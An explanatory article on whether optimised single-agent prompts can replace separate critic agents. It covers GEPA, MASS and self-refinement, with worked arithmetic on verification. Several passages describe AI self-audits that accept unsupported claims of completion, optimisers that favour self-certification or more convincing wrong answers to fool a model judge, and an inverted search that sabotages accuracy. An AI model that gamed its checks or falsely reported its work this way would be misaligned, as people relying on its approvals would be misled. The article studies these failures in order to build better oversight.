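# Optimised single-agent routines and separate critic agents in language model pipelines

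## What critic agents do, and what replacing one would mean

A large language model is a program that reads text and produces more text. Its prompt is the instruction someone wrote for it. Its context is all the input it uses to produce its next output, including the prompt, earlier conversation, files and the results of any tools. The trained network is called the base model. An agent is a base model with particular instructions and usually some tools, such as the ability to run code, so two agents can share a base model and differ only in their prompts. Developers often join several agents into a pipeline, where each agent's output becomes input to the next.

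In a very common pipeline, a generator produces an answer, a program or a proof, and a critic checks it. The critic requires extra model calls, and somebody has to build and maintain it. Developers could instead write the checking into the generator's own instructions and drop the critic. They could improve those instructions with a prompt optimiser, a program that automatically rewrites prompts to raise a score on example tasks. Whether this loses anything depends on what the critic was for. It may have improved the final answers, and it may also have given people who rely on those answers some reason to believe them. Removing the critic can take away that reason even if the answers stay just as good.

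### The loop in one small example

Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), a recipe for developers, shows the whole mechanism in a page of Python. The task is to write a stack, a list where items are added and removed at one end only. The stack must support push, which adds an item, pop, which removes the latest one, and getMin, which returns the smallest item in the stack. Each operation must take the same time however large the stack is.

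The program first calls the model with the generator's prompt and the task. The model returned a draft that keeps a second stack beside the main one to record each new minimum. The program then calls the model again with only the critic's prompt, the task and the draft, so the critic never sees the reasoning that the generator wrote before its code. The critic's prompt contains instructions to evaluate the draft's correctness, speed and style without solving the task, and to return a verdict (PASS, NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT or FAIL) with feedback. If the verdict is PASS, the program returns the draft. Otherwise, it adds the earlier attempts and the feedback to the generator's context and repeats the process, with no limit on the number of rounds.

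In the recorded run, the critic's first verdict was NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT. It rated the algorithm correct and fast enough, but recommended raising errors on an empty stack and adding type hints, documentation and some handling of invalid input. The second draft made all these changes, including a check that raises an error when anyone pushes something other than a whole number. Someone who wants a stack of prices can therefore no longer push 2.5, which the first version accepted. So a critic can do harm even when all its comments sound reasonable, and nothing in this loop ran either program to check whether the second draft was better.

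*GRADRAG* (Pedinotti and Santus, 2026) traces the pattern back to two systems from 2023. One of them, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), used a single model with separate prompts for writing a draft, giving feedback on it and revising it. The cycle repeated up to four times or until the feedback signalled a stop. The feedback call received only its own prompt, the task and the current draft, so in structure it was a separate critic that shared the generator's weights (the numbers set during training). The loop raised scores by about 20 points on average across seven tasks, but in maths it raised GPT-4's score only from 92.9% to 93.1%.

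The other system, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), added tests and a memory. For programming tasks, it had the model write up to six small tests and ran them. After a failure, it called the model again to write a note on what had gone wrong, and included that note in the context for the next attempt. Accuracy rose from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, but fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, another such set. The tests seem to account for much of the difference. Of the programs that passed them, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP.

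### The same job as a single routine

The stack job needs one prompt when it is written as a single routine. The prompt could tell the model to write the class, check the code against each of the three operations, run it on a short sequence in which the smallest item appears twice, fix whatever fails and check again, and return the code when nothing fails. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tried a general instruction of this sort on coding agents, asking them to run the finished work through its intended interface, inspect the output and fix the defects.

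Replacing the loop with the routine changes two things besides the number of calls. First, the agent audits its own work, with its plan, its reading of the task and its reasons for thinking that the code works already in its context. Second, the check becomes optional. In the loop, ordinary Python code releases a draft only after a PASS, whereas in the routine the agent decides whether it has checked, how thoroughly, and when to stop.

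### Checks that run something and checks that only read

If the generator had recorded a new minimum only when an item was strictly smaller than the current one, pushing 2, 1 and 1 and then popping once would leave a 1 on the stack, but getMin would return 2. A five-line test is an executed check, and it would expose this fault regardless of anyone's opinion of the code. The critic in Anthropic's example makes a judged check. It reads the code and gives an opinion, and it may not notice the missing equals sign.

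*From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such pipelines, treats unit tests and similar checks as strong evidence for repairing programs, but warns that written critiques can drift or hallucinate. A small experiment in Reflexion tested both kinds of feedback on 50 hard Rust programming problems. The plain model solved 60%. With reflection but no tests, it solved 52%, because it could not tell when a program was already correct and kept editing. With tests but no written reflection, it again solved 60%, so finding faults was not enough to fix them. With both, it solved 68%.

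Running a test doesn't show whether its expected result is correct, though. In both drafts of the stack, pop removes the top item and returns nothing, whereas many programmers expect it to return the item. If the generator wrote its own tests from the same interpretation of pop, they would pass even though both the code and the tests were wrong.

Both a single-agent routine and a separate critic can check code by running tests or only by reading it. If an experiment compares a critic that runs code with a self-audit that only rereads it, two things differ at once, so better results from the critic would not show that using a separate agent was the cause.

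### Three things "replace" could mean

In the most demanding sense, replacing a critic means that the single agent produces the same outputs as the pipeline, with the same probabilities. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, prove a result of this kind for pipelines whose agents all share one base model. Their single agent keeps one running conversation and, at each step, receives the instructions for whichever role comes next. The same model therefore continues from the same instructions and history in both systems. If the transcript up to one step has the same distribution in both, so does the next step, and by induction so does the whole transcript. The proof requires that tools behave deterministically, that the choice of next role depends only on the visible history and the tools' outputs, and that the model either generates its outputs without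 randomness or uses the same random numbers in both systems.

The theorem also assumes that every role sees the whole history, but Anthropic's critic sees only the task and the latest draft. Moving that critic into the generator's conversation changes the model's context, so its verdicts can differ and the theorem no longer applies.

A weaker sense of replacing a critic, and the usual one in benchmark comparisons, is achieving equal accuracy with the same compute or less. Compute matters because the critic's calls could be used for something else, so a checking loop can beat a single draft and still be a poor use of those calls. In *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave several methods the same budget of 16 generations per problem on MATH500, a set of maths problems. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, a majority vote over 16 independent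 answers scored 81.3%. Debates among copies of the model scored between 76.0% and 80.2%, and 16 rounds of self-refinement scored 71.5%.

Another consideration is assurance, meaning whether the system's approval is still as informative to the person who relies on it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) adopts the principle that a builder's own tests never count as evidence by themselves. In its experiment, a coding agent built three small services from written specifications and wrote tests for them. Its programs were correct in all 15 runs, so a critic could not have improved their accuracy. Sion and April then ran the tests against 46 versions of the services, each with one planted fault. The builder's tests caught 85.1% of the faults, while tests from a verifier, which was the same model in a fresh context, caught 95.4%. For example, the builder correctly tied a payment's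 anti-duplication key to the user rather than the login session, but it never tested this, so its tests would have missed a later change that broke it.

The comparison behind that margin is uneven, because the verifier also received altered programs that its tests had missed and could add tests to catch them. Working from the specification alone, it caught 90.6%. It also raised false alarms. Used as an automatic gate, its tests would have blocked a correct program in 8 of the 15 runs, even after Sion and April corrected a bug in their own test harness. Still, the critic here makes a real difference to what anyone can conclude from passed tests, even though it makes no difference to the answers.

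*Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) describes a self-audit that failed in this last sense only. A Phi model reviewed its own plan and listed exactly what it had to do, then accepted its own unsupported claim to have done it. The paper argues that careful wording cannot make a verifier independent. The surrounding system has to supply fixed requirements for evidence, proof from outside the model, an unalterable record of failed attempts, and the power to stop the job from closing.

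### What a separate critic can have

A fresh context is the easiest advantage to give a critic. Models tend to favour their own work, and a fresh context at least keeps the generator's argument for the work out of the critic's input.

A separate critic can also have different weights. Models with different training should make partly different mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues use one model, Qwen3.7-Plus, as the critic for seven different coding models. But using a different model doesn't always help. When Sion and April swapped in a verifier from another provider, it caught 85.1% of the faults, the same as the builder's own score. (They tried only one pair of models, so the second may have been the weaker tester.) Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, gave one small model's worked solutions to another on 500 arithmetic problems. The effect depended heavily on which model supplied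 the solutions. Llama 3.2's score fell from 83.8% to 67.4% when it was given Mistral's solutions, while Mistral's rose from 34.6% to 85.2% when it was given Llama 3.2's.

A critic may also have extra information or tools, such as a live copy of the system, retrieved documents or hidden tests. A single routine can have much of this too, since one agent can also run code. But one agent cannot have information that the system withholds from the generator. Sion and April's builder sees only the inputs on which its program failed, never the verifier's tests, because an agent that can see the tests may start writing its program just to pass them.

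Finally, a critic can have a different training goal. Developers can reward one model for finding faults and another for finishing work. Sion and April call the general idea incentive independence, and point out that a verifier rewarded for a successful pipeline has the same incentives as the builder, even if its prompt describes it as a verifier. They add that the builder's own loop should not be able to start, configure or stop the verifier, a requirement that a single routine cannot meet because its checks are part of that loop.

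### The arithmetic of checking

Five numbers describe one round of checking and revision:

- p, the generator's accuracy: the share of first drafts that are right
- d, the detection rate: the share of wrong drafts that the check rejects
- f, the false-alarm rate: the share of right drafts that the check rejects
- r, the repair rate: the share of rejected wrong drafts that revision puts right
- b, the rate at which revision spoils a right draft after a false alarm

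A right draft ends up wrong only if the check rejects it and the revision spoils it, which happens with probability fb. A wrong draft ends up right only if the check catches it and the revision repairs it, which happens with probability dr. So

final accuracy = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)dr.

If p = 0.7, d = 0.6, f = 0.1, r = 0.5 and b = 0.3, then fb = 0.03 and dr = 0.30, and final accuracy is 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.679 + 0.090 = 0.769, or about 77%.

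How far to trust an approval is a separate calculation, and r and b play no part in it. The check approves a right first draft with probability 1 − f and a wrong one with probability 1 − d, so the share of approved first drafts that are right is

p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)] = 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.12) = 0.84.

If the generator and reviser stay the same but a check that approves nearly everything replaces the critic, with d = 0.05 and f = 0.01, final accuracy is 0.7 × 0.997 + 0.3 × 0.025 = 0.705. An approved first draft is right with probability 0.693 / 0.978 = 0.709. The table gives counts for both cases over 1,000 tasks.

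| Per 1,000 tasks | d = 0.6, f = 0.1 | d = 0.05, f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Right drafts approved | 630 | 693 |
| Right drafts rejected (false alarms) | 70 | 7 |
| Wrong drafts rejected | 180 | 15 |
| Wrong drafts approved (false acceptances) | 120 | 285 |
| Right drafts spoiled in revision | 21 | 2.1 |
| Wrong drafts repaired | 90 | 7.5 |
| Right final answers | 769 | 705.4 |
| Right among approved first drafts | 630 of 750 (84%) | 693 of 978 (71%) |

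The right-hand column is self-certification: a self-audit whose approval is nearly as likely for wrong work as for right work. The ratio (1 − f)/(1 − d) measures this. It says how many times likelier approval is for a right draft than for a wrong one, and it is 2.25 for the useful critic and 1.04 for the self-certifying check. At exactly 1, an approval would carry no information at all. (The few rejections in the right-hand column do carry some, since 15 of the 22 fall on wrong drafts. There are just very few of them.)

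In Self-Refine's maths tests, ChatGPT approved almost all of its own answers. Its first answers were right 74.8% of the time, so about a quarter were wrong, yet 94% of its feedback amounted to "everything looks good". Even if the other 6% all concerned wrong answers, the feedback caught less than a quarter of the errors. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain from revising grew to 5 points or more.

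Repeating the round helps up to a limit. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) works out where accuracy on a single question settles if the model repeatedly re-examines its latest answer at constant rates. In the notation above, and assuming all questions are alike, the limit is dr/(dr + fb) = 0.30/0.33, or about 91%. Anthropic's loop would do worse because it stops at the first approval, so a wrong draft that is approved never gets corrected. With the same numbers and unlimited rounds, its accuracy would be about 81%. Every answer it returns has then been approved, so 81% is also the chance that an approved answer is correct. This is lower than the 84% for approved first drafts because the drafts approved in later rounds come from a pool with a smaller share of correct answers.

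The same check can help a weak generator and hurt a strong one. Reitich shows that revision raises accuracy only if dr, the share of wrong answers repaired, is greater than fb, the share of right answers spoiled, multiplied by p/(1 − p), where p is the initial accuracy. This multiplier is 3 at an accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. Two results in Zhang (2026), *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, illustrate the effect. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4% on grade-school maths, repaired 35% of its wrong answers, spoiled 19.1% of its right ones, and gained 25.5 points. Llama-3.1-70B started at 89.3% on yes-or-no reading questions. It also repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, but it lost 1.1 points.

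Results like these give only the products dr and fb, not the four separate rates, and many published results give less. Reitich takes a well-known case in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. It may have spoiled 8 answers and repaired none, or spoiled 17 and repaired all 9 of its errors. These totals also don't show whether the answers the model approved were more likely to be right. When the useful critic from the table reviews a generator that is right 95% of the time, accuracy drops to 93.7%, but the first drafts it approves are right 97.7% of the time, so it makes sense to remove the revision step and keep the critic's verdict.

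## How the GEPA optimiser writes checks into a prompt

A prompt optimiser tries to raise the score given by a metric, a program that grades the pipeline's output. It does not change the model's weights. Testing each prompt requires rollouts, each of which is one complete run of the pipeline on one example. Rollouts take time and money, so a good optimiser has to learn a lot from a few of them.

MIPROv2, a widely used optimiser, drafts several instructions and sets of worked examples for each prompt, then searches statistically for the best combination. TextGrad has a model criticise the prompt after each run, then has a model rewrite the prompt to address the collected criticisms, always working from the best version so far. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), short for Genetic-Pareto, keeps the written criticism but changes how the optimiser chooses which version to work on.

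### One round of GEPA

GEPA uses two sets of example tasks: a training set to learn from, and a validation set that it uses only for scores. It keeps a pool of candidates, each of which is a complete set of prompts for the pipeline. At first the pool holds only the developer's starting prompts. One round then goes like this:

1. GEPA picks a candidate from the pool and chooses one of its prompts to change, taking the prompts in turn.
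2. It runs the candidate on three training tasks and records what the model wrote, including its reasoning and any tool calls.
3. The metric returns a score for each run and, where possible, some text that explains the score, such as a compiler's error message or a list of documents that a search missed.
4. A model reads the current prompt, the records and the feedback, and writes a new version of the prompt.
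5. GEPA reruns the same three tasks with the new prompt. If the score hasn't risen, it throws the new candidate away. If it has, the candidate joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the whole validation set.

When the rollouts run out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the validation set. The standing instructions for step 4 tell the model to "identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and put it in the prompt, because the agent may not have it later. The prompt therefore includes details from the training tasks by design.

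The Pareto part of the name refers to step 1. Suppose candidate A solves validation tasks 1 and 3, B solves only task 2, and C solves only task 1. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every task. It then picks A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, in proportion to the number of tasks on which each has the top score. B has a lower average than A, but its prompt must contain something that A's lacks, and an optimiser that always continued from the candidate with the best average would never build on it. On four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B, GEPA's selection method gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 for always continuing from the best candidate.

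GEPA can also merge two candidates that share an ancestor if it has changed different prompts in each. The merged candidate keeps both sets of changes. Agrawal and colleagues tested merging on two models. It raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 65.2 to 66.4 and lowered Qwen3 8B's from 54.9 to 52.4.

### What it gained

Both models are small and now old. The six benchmarks cover different tasks. HotpotQA contains questions whose answers draw on several Wikipedia articles, and HoVer measures whether a pipeline finds the articles needed to check a claim. IFBench sets rules for the form of an answer. In PUPA, a trusted model must get help from an outside model without passing on the user's private details. AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math are sets of maths problems.

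The table gives the scores for Qwen3 8B. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the model's weights, used 24,000 rollouts on every benchmark.

| Qwen3 8B | Starting prompts | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 55.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 81.6 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
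| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 20.0 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in the conference version of *GEPA* that the optimiser scored 6 points higher than GRPO on average and used up to 35 times fewer rollouts. The largest reduction was on IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompts after 678 rollouts. But those prompts scored only 1.7 points higher than the starting prompts, a difference of about five of the 294 test answers. On AIME, GRPO scored 6 points higher than GEPA.

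With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2, compared with 58.7 for MIPROv2 and 59.1 for TextGrad. All the GEPA runs on that model cost $86 in total.

Only the two maths benchmarks use a single prompt for the whole task. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 49.3% to 59.3% on AIME and from 58.2% to 64.1% on LiveBench-Math. The other four benchmarks use pipelines of two or more model calls both before and after optimisation, so GEPA's gains there don't show that one agent can do the work of several.

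### Which lines are checks

The last call in the HotpotQA pipeline receives the question and two summaries of what the searches found. Its starting prompt just names these inputs and the output. GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 mini is several hundred words long, and part of it describes judged checks that a critic could have made. The model must compare the two summaries, and "if the summaries conflict, use domain expertise and authoritative knowledge to resolve" the conflict or else state the uncertainty. It must also "verify dates or historical claims with domain knowledge". This call has no search tool, so the model can only check a date against what it remembers from training.

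Other lines are about the form of the answer rather than whether it is true. For example, "Provide only the specific nickname or name when asked" is presumably there because a full sentence would not match the reference answer.

The HoVer prompts for Qwen3 8B include an instruction to verify historical timelines, with the example "Ali Qushji died in 1474, not the 1960s". Qushji was a fifteenth-century astronomer, and the check evidently came from a training task that put his work in the wrong century. A critic might have caught the same mistake by looking him up. The correction stays in the optimised prompt permanently, along with the general instruction, which may or may not help with similar mistakes.

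The PUPA prompt looks even more like an audit, because it requires the model to write a paragraph explaining how it found and removed the private details. The metric scores only the quality of the final response and the share of private details that leaked, so a false explanation doesn't lower the score. Writing the explanation may still help the model notice a name it should remove, but it gives a reader very little evidence that the request is safe to send.

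### From three maths problems to a new instruction

DSPy, a Python framework for building language model pipelines, includes GEPA. DSPy's *Tutorial* on AIME problems includes the log of a GEPA run. The program makes a single call to GPT-4.1 mini, with the instruction to solve the problem and give the answer in the correct format. With this instruction, it scored 46.7% on the test problems.

In the first round, GEPA ran the program on three training problems, and two of the answers were right. For a wrong answer, the metric returns feedback that marks it as wrong, gives the correct answer and includes a full written solution, with a suggestion to think about what can be learned from the solution. GPT-5, a stronger model than the one solving the problems, used the results and feedback to write the new prompt.

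The new prompt specifies reasoning that "ends with a quick verification". It also includes advice on specific kinds of problem, such as those in which a three-digit number has the same digits in a different order when written in base 9. For these, it gives the equation to set up, a reminder that base-9 digits run only from 0 to 8, and a final instruction to "Solve within digit bounds and verify." A critic with a marking scheme would check much the same things.

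The prompt also has an instruction to put only the final value in the answer field, "e.g., 227, 585, 601". These seem to be the answers to the three training problems. 227 is 272 in base 9, which fits the digit problem. The prompt also gives advice on numbers that read the same backwards in both base 10 and base 8, and 585 is 1111 in base 8. So when GEPA reruns the three problems to see whether the new prompt does better, the prompt already contains the methods and apparently the answers, which makes a better score weak evidence of improvement. The 45 validation problems are a better test because the model that rewrites the prompt never sees them.

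### The second call on IFBench

IFBench has rules such as "answer only with yes or no", or a requirement to use a certain word at least three times. Agrawal and colleagues built a two-call program for it. The first call answers the query, and the second receives the query and the draft. The second call's starting prompt is "Ensure the response is correct and adheres to the given constraints", and its output is the final answer. It acts as both critic and reviser but gives no verdict, so anyone using the answer can't tell whether it found a problem in the draft.

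In these experiments GEPA rewrites prompts but doesn't change the pipeline structure, so it could not have removed the second call even if that call had become useless. Maestro, an optimiser that can change the structure, adds a further validation step on IFBench. An optimised system can therefore still contain a checking role, and the IFBench scores don't show a win for single agents because the pipeline GEPA optimised still includes the second call.

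GEPA's prompt for that call is odd, though, because it never mentions the draft. MIPROv2's version for GPT-4.1 mini keeps the original job of checking the first call's draft, and includes an instruction to "carefully verify that the response fully meets all specified constraints". GEPA's version describes the task as reading a query and writing a response that obeys every instruction in it, and the last step is to "review your output against the instructions". The model still receives the draft as an input and may well use it, but the prompt now instructs it to check its own answer. The system with GEPA's prompts scored 56.0%, against 47.8% with the starting prompts and 49.2% with MIPROv2's. Perhaps the first call had become redundant by then, but Agrawal and colleagues did not test the second call alone.

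The Qwen3 8B version has a more obvious fault. Both of its prompts tell the model to always begin by repeating the user's query word for word. Requests to repeat the query must have been common in the training tasks, but the IFBench test uses 58 new rules. If a rule says to answer only with yes or no, repeating the query first breaks it, and the call meant to enforce the rules will add a violation to a draft that had none. GEPA still scored slightly higher than the starting prompts here, but the merged version scored 28.2%, well below them.

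### Is this verification?

GEPA's optimised prompts contain checks, and scores rise, but the evaluator that guided the search had information that is not available when a pipeline works on new tasks. On AIME it had the correct answers and written solutions, on HotpotQA the list of documents that the searches should have found, and on IFBench a record of which rules each answer broke. The optimised prompt contains guidance drawn from this information, which the agent then applies without access to it, so GEPA has not simply moved a pipeline's critic into the prompt.

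Such notes can help a lot. The prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9 points, so they can't just be correcting errors specific to Qwen3 8B. But the notes cover the kinds of failure that appeared in the examples, and a critic that examines each new answer might catch other kinds.

A higher score doesn't show that the checks in the prompt work, either, because the metric scores only the final answer. In the previous section's worked example, a useful critic raised accuracy from 70% to 77%. An optimiser could get the same result by adding facts and format rules until 77% of first drafts were right, even if the prompt ended with a "review your output" line that never caught an error. The two systems get the same score, so GEPA has no basis for choosing between them. But with the useful critic, 84% of the drafts that pass the check are right, compared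 with 77% in the other system, where every draft passes.

GEPA also accepts or rejects a rewritten prompt as a whole. Agrawal and colleagues did not test prompts with the checking lines removed and the facts and format rules kept, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the checks.

A metric could reward good self-assessment as well as good answers. The current GEPA software has an option for classification tasks that penalises lucky guesses, using the probabilities the model gave its answers. Training can also reward honest self-assessment directly, as in the work on proofs described later. The runs above did not reward self-assessment in either of these ways.

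### When the score is a model's approval

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers often use a model as the judge. Suppose a pipeline is right 70% of the time, and the judge approves 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the same rates as the useful critic in the earlier table. If the score is the share of answers the judge approves, the pipeline gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

The optimiser then tries two new prompts. One raises the pipeline's accuracy to 80% and its score to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. The other leaves accuracy at 70% but makes the wrong answers more convincing, so the judge approves 60% of them. Its score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81, so the optimiser chooses it. The pipeline is no more accurate than before, and the chance that an approved answer is right has dropped from 84% to 78%.

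If the score is the agent's own approval of its work, the optimiser can raise it even more easily. An instruction to approve everything scores 100%, so the optimiser selects for self-certification.

Nothing in GEPA limits it to writing useful instructions. DSPy's *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA* notes in a recommendation that "the optimizer selects for what the metric rewards". Agrawal and colleagues demonstrated this by inverting the score, so that GEPA searched for prompts that made the model fail without contradicting the task. It found one that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. The prompt adds remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an otherwise normal instruction, and most of the responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting rule instead of an answer.

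Ordinary metrics have unintended gaps. DSPy's *Tutorial* on private queries optimises the PUPA pipeline with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The judge assesses whether the pipeline's response is at least as good as a reference response, then repeats the comparison with the two swapped. The code fails the response only if the judge favours the reference both times. If the two verdicts conflict, the response passes, so a judge that always answered yes, or always answered no, would pass everything. That may be a reasonable way to treat ties in a one-off measurement, but during optimisation a prompt can earn full marks for quality by producing responses that the judge assesses inconsistently. The tutorial doesn't show this happening, but the metric wouldn't reveal it if it did.

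In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research*, Câmara, Slot and Zavrel (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini for the agents, the optimiser and the judge. Their pipeline searches the web and writes long reports. Starting from one-line prompts, GEPA with instructions tailored to the task raised the average score from 0.513 to 0.705. Prompts that experts had refined for more than a year scored 0.667.

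The judge based 60% of the score on criteria that computer scientists had written for each question. But another 30% depended on the share of claims with a citation and the share of citations with a verbatim excerpt, and a prompt can raise the second share just by demanding more excerpts. Câmara and colleagues warn that such a judge may favour long answers or a style like its own. With only 50 test questions and no human grading of the reports, it is hard to say how much of the gain a reader would notice. Testing on tasks with known answers, kept out of the search, would at least show when the judge's score and real accuracy start to diverge.

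### A model that writes the prompt in one step

GEPA runs a new search for every pipeline. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026) instead trained a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to write an improved prompt in one step. During training, the small model writes several prompts for a larger one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose weights stay fixed. The larger model attempts a batch of tasks with each prompt, and reinforcement learning adjusts the small model's weights so that it writes more prompts like those that did well.

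In some experiments, the small model also saw a store of earlier prompts with their scores and written critiques of their failures. Training is meant to gradually build into the small model's weights the lessons that GEPA would work out over many rounds of reflection. On one task, training levelled off after 102 steps with the store and 195 without it. The critiques compare the larger model's responses with the correct answers, so this method depends on an outside evaluator as much as GEPA does.

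| Success rate (%) | Starting prompt | GEPA | Trained prompt writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck Languages (errors in bracket matching) | 63.3 | 79.2 | 91.3 |
| Web of Lies (who is telling the truth) | 52.5 | 67.5 | 90.1 |
| Disambiguation QA (what a pronoun refers to) | 57.1 | 63.9 | 65.4 |
| τ-bench retail (customer service with tools) | 73.9 | 82.6 | 91.3 |
| τ-bench airline (customer service with tools) | 65.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 |

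The trained prompt writer beat GEPA on all five tasks, though its lead on Disambiguation QA could easily be chance, and each of the three reasoning tasks had fewer than 50 test questions. The results also only partly support the claim that it writes a good prompt in one step, because Sayana and colleagues trained it on the same kinds of task that they tested and chose the final prompts by their scores on an evaluation set. They did not try it on a task it had never seen, where writing a good prompt in one step would save the most work.

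The Dyck Languages result is relevant to critics because the task is to check existing work. The model receives a string of brackets with step-by-step working, and must find the first step that contains a mistake. The starting prompt already included instructions to work through the brackets and compare. The final prompt adds instructions to treat the original string as the only authority and rebuild every step from it, with the warning "Do not rely on the characters mentioned in the individual 'thoughts'". Sayana and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over GEPA's prompt to this distrust of the working. GEPA's prompt also includes instructions to trace the brackets independently, but puts less emphasis on the danger that the working refers to characters that aren't in the string. An optimiser can therefore improve a critic's prompt too, so an experiment that compares an optimised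 single routine with a critic using a hand-written prompt favours the routine.

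## Whether optimisers keep the critic when they can choose

GEPA changes only prompts, so it cannot remove a useless critic. Other optimisers can also add or remove model calls. When such an optimiser can tune a single agent, add a critic, or add another kind of agent, the design it selects is evidence about how critics affect accuracy. The strength of that evidence depends on which options the optimiser actually tried, whether their prompts were equally good, and how many more test questions the selected design answered correctly than the others.

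### How MASS searches

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Design*, describe MASS (Multi-Agent System Search), an optimiser from Google. Their main results come from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that is now several generations old. MASS builds pipelines from five kinds of block:

- Aggregate: several agents answer independently, and the most common answer wins.
- Reflect: a critic reviews an answer and the model revises it, for up to four rounds.
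- Debate: agents read one another's answers and update their own.
- Summarise: an agent condenses long documents before anyone answers.
- Execute: the pipeline runs the generated code, and a critic reads the results.

The search has three stages:

1. MASS tunes the prompt of a single agent. It then tunes the smallest version of each block, such as one generator with one critic, and records the block's score on a validation set.
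2. Using those prompts, it assembles ten pipelines of up to ten agents each, scores them, and keeps the best.
3. It tunes all the prompts in the winning pipeline together.

When MASS assembles pipelines, it favours blocks that did well on their own. It divides each block's score by the tuned single agent's score to get the block's influence, I. The probability that block i is available for a given pipeline is then

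p_i = exp(I_i / 0.05) / Σ_j exp(I_j / 0.05).

Suppose debate beats the single agent by 5%, while three other blocks, including reflection, score 2% below the single agent. Their influences are 1.05 and 0.98, so debate is available with probability 57% and each of the others with probability 14%. Reflection would then be available for only one or two of the ten pipelines. A winning pipeline may therefore lack a critic because MASS measured a small loss from a single round of reflection and rarely tried it again.

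### One tuned agent against a critic

Before building MASS, Zhou and colleagues tuned one agent's prompt and compared it with three methods that used standard prompts: majority voting, self-refinement and debate. They tested them on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. When the methods used similar numbers of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers charge for), the tuned agent was more accurate than any of the other three. Voting among several tuned agents kept improving accuracy as the token count rose, after the untuned methods had levelled off.

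On the 100 test problems, the tuned agent scored 79.3% with one call per problem. A vote over nine untuned answers scored 77.3%, self-refinement with up to five rounds scored 79.7%, and a ten-call debate scored 78.7%. With so few problems, these differences are well within chance, so tuning one prompt helped about as much here as adding a critic and took much less compute.

The critic kept its standard prompt, so this doesn't show that a tuned agent makes a tuned critic unnecessary. The critic may also have prompted few revisions. In a comparison of token use that seems to come from the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same problems, nine independent answers took 3,013 output tokens, or about 335 each. Self-refinement took 850 in total, enough for a draft, a review and little more. The loop stops when the critic judges the answer correct, so the critic presumably approved most answers almost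 at once.

MASS's first stage offers a fairer comparison because it tunes every block. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several Wikipedia articles, only debate beat the tuned single agent, by about 3%. The other blocks, including reflection, made no difference or lowered the score. The 3% gain is uncertain because the question sets are small (50 for validation and 100 for testing), but there is no sign of a benefit from a critic.

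### Where MASS kept its critics

The final pipelines for Gemini 1.5 Pro show a clear pattern. DROP tests reading comprehension and some arithmetic, MuSiQue and 2WikiMQA resemble HotpotQA, and the last three tasks involve code.

| Task | Parallel answers | Rounds of reflection | Rounds of debate | Runs code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9 | 0 | 0 | not an option |
| DROP | 5 | 0 | 0 | not an option |
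| HotpotQA | 5 | 0 | 1 | not an option |
| MuSiQue | 3 | 0 | 2 | not an option |
| 2WikiMQA | 3 | 0 | 1 | not an option |
| MBPP | 1 | 4 | 0 | yes |
| HumanEval | 1 | 3 | 0 | yes |
| LiveCodeBench (predicting a test's output) | 3 | 1 | 1 | yes |

MASS kept a critic on all three tasks where the pipeline could run code, but on none of the five where the critic could only read the answer.

On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, tuning the single agent's prompt didn't improve its score, which went from 68.8% to 67.0%. The best tuned block reached 80.3%, and the final pipeline reached 86.5%. But on MATH, tuning the single agent accounted for 17 of the 22 points that MASS gained.

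The critic on MBPP receives the test cases, the results of running the program on them, and the expected answers, which the single agent lacked. Self-refinement without this information scored 63.7%, below the 68.3% of a plain single answer, so the gain seems to come from the tests rather than from a second opinion. On LiveCodeBench, the critic hardly criticises, because its starting prompt just tells it to copy the executed program's output into the answer.

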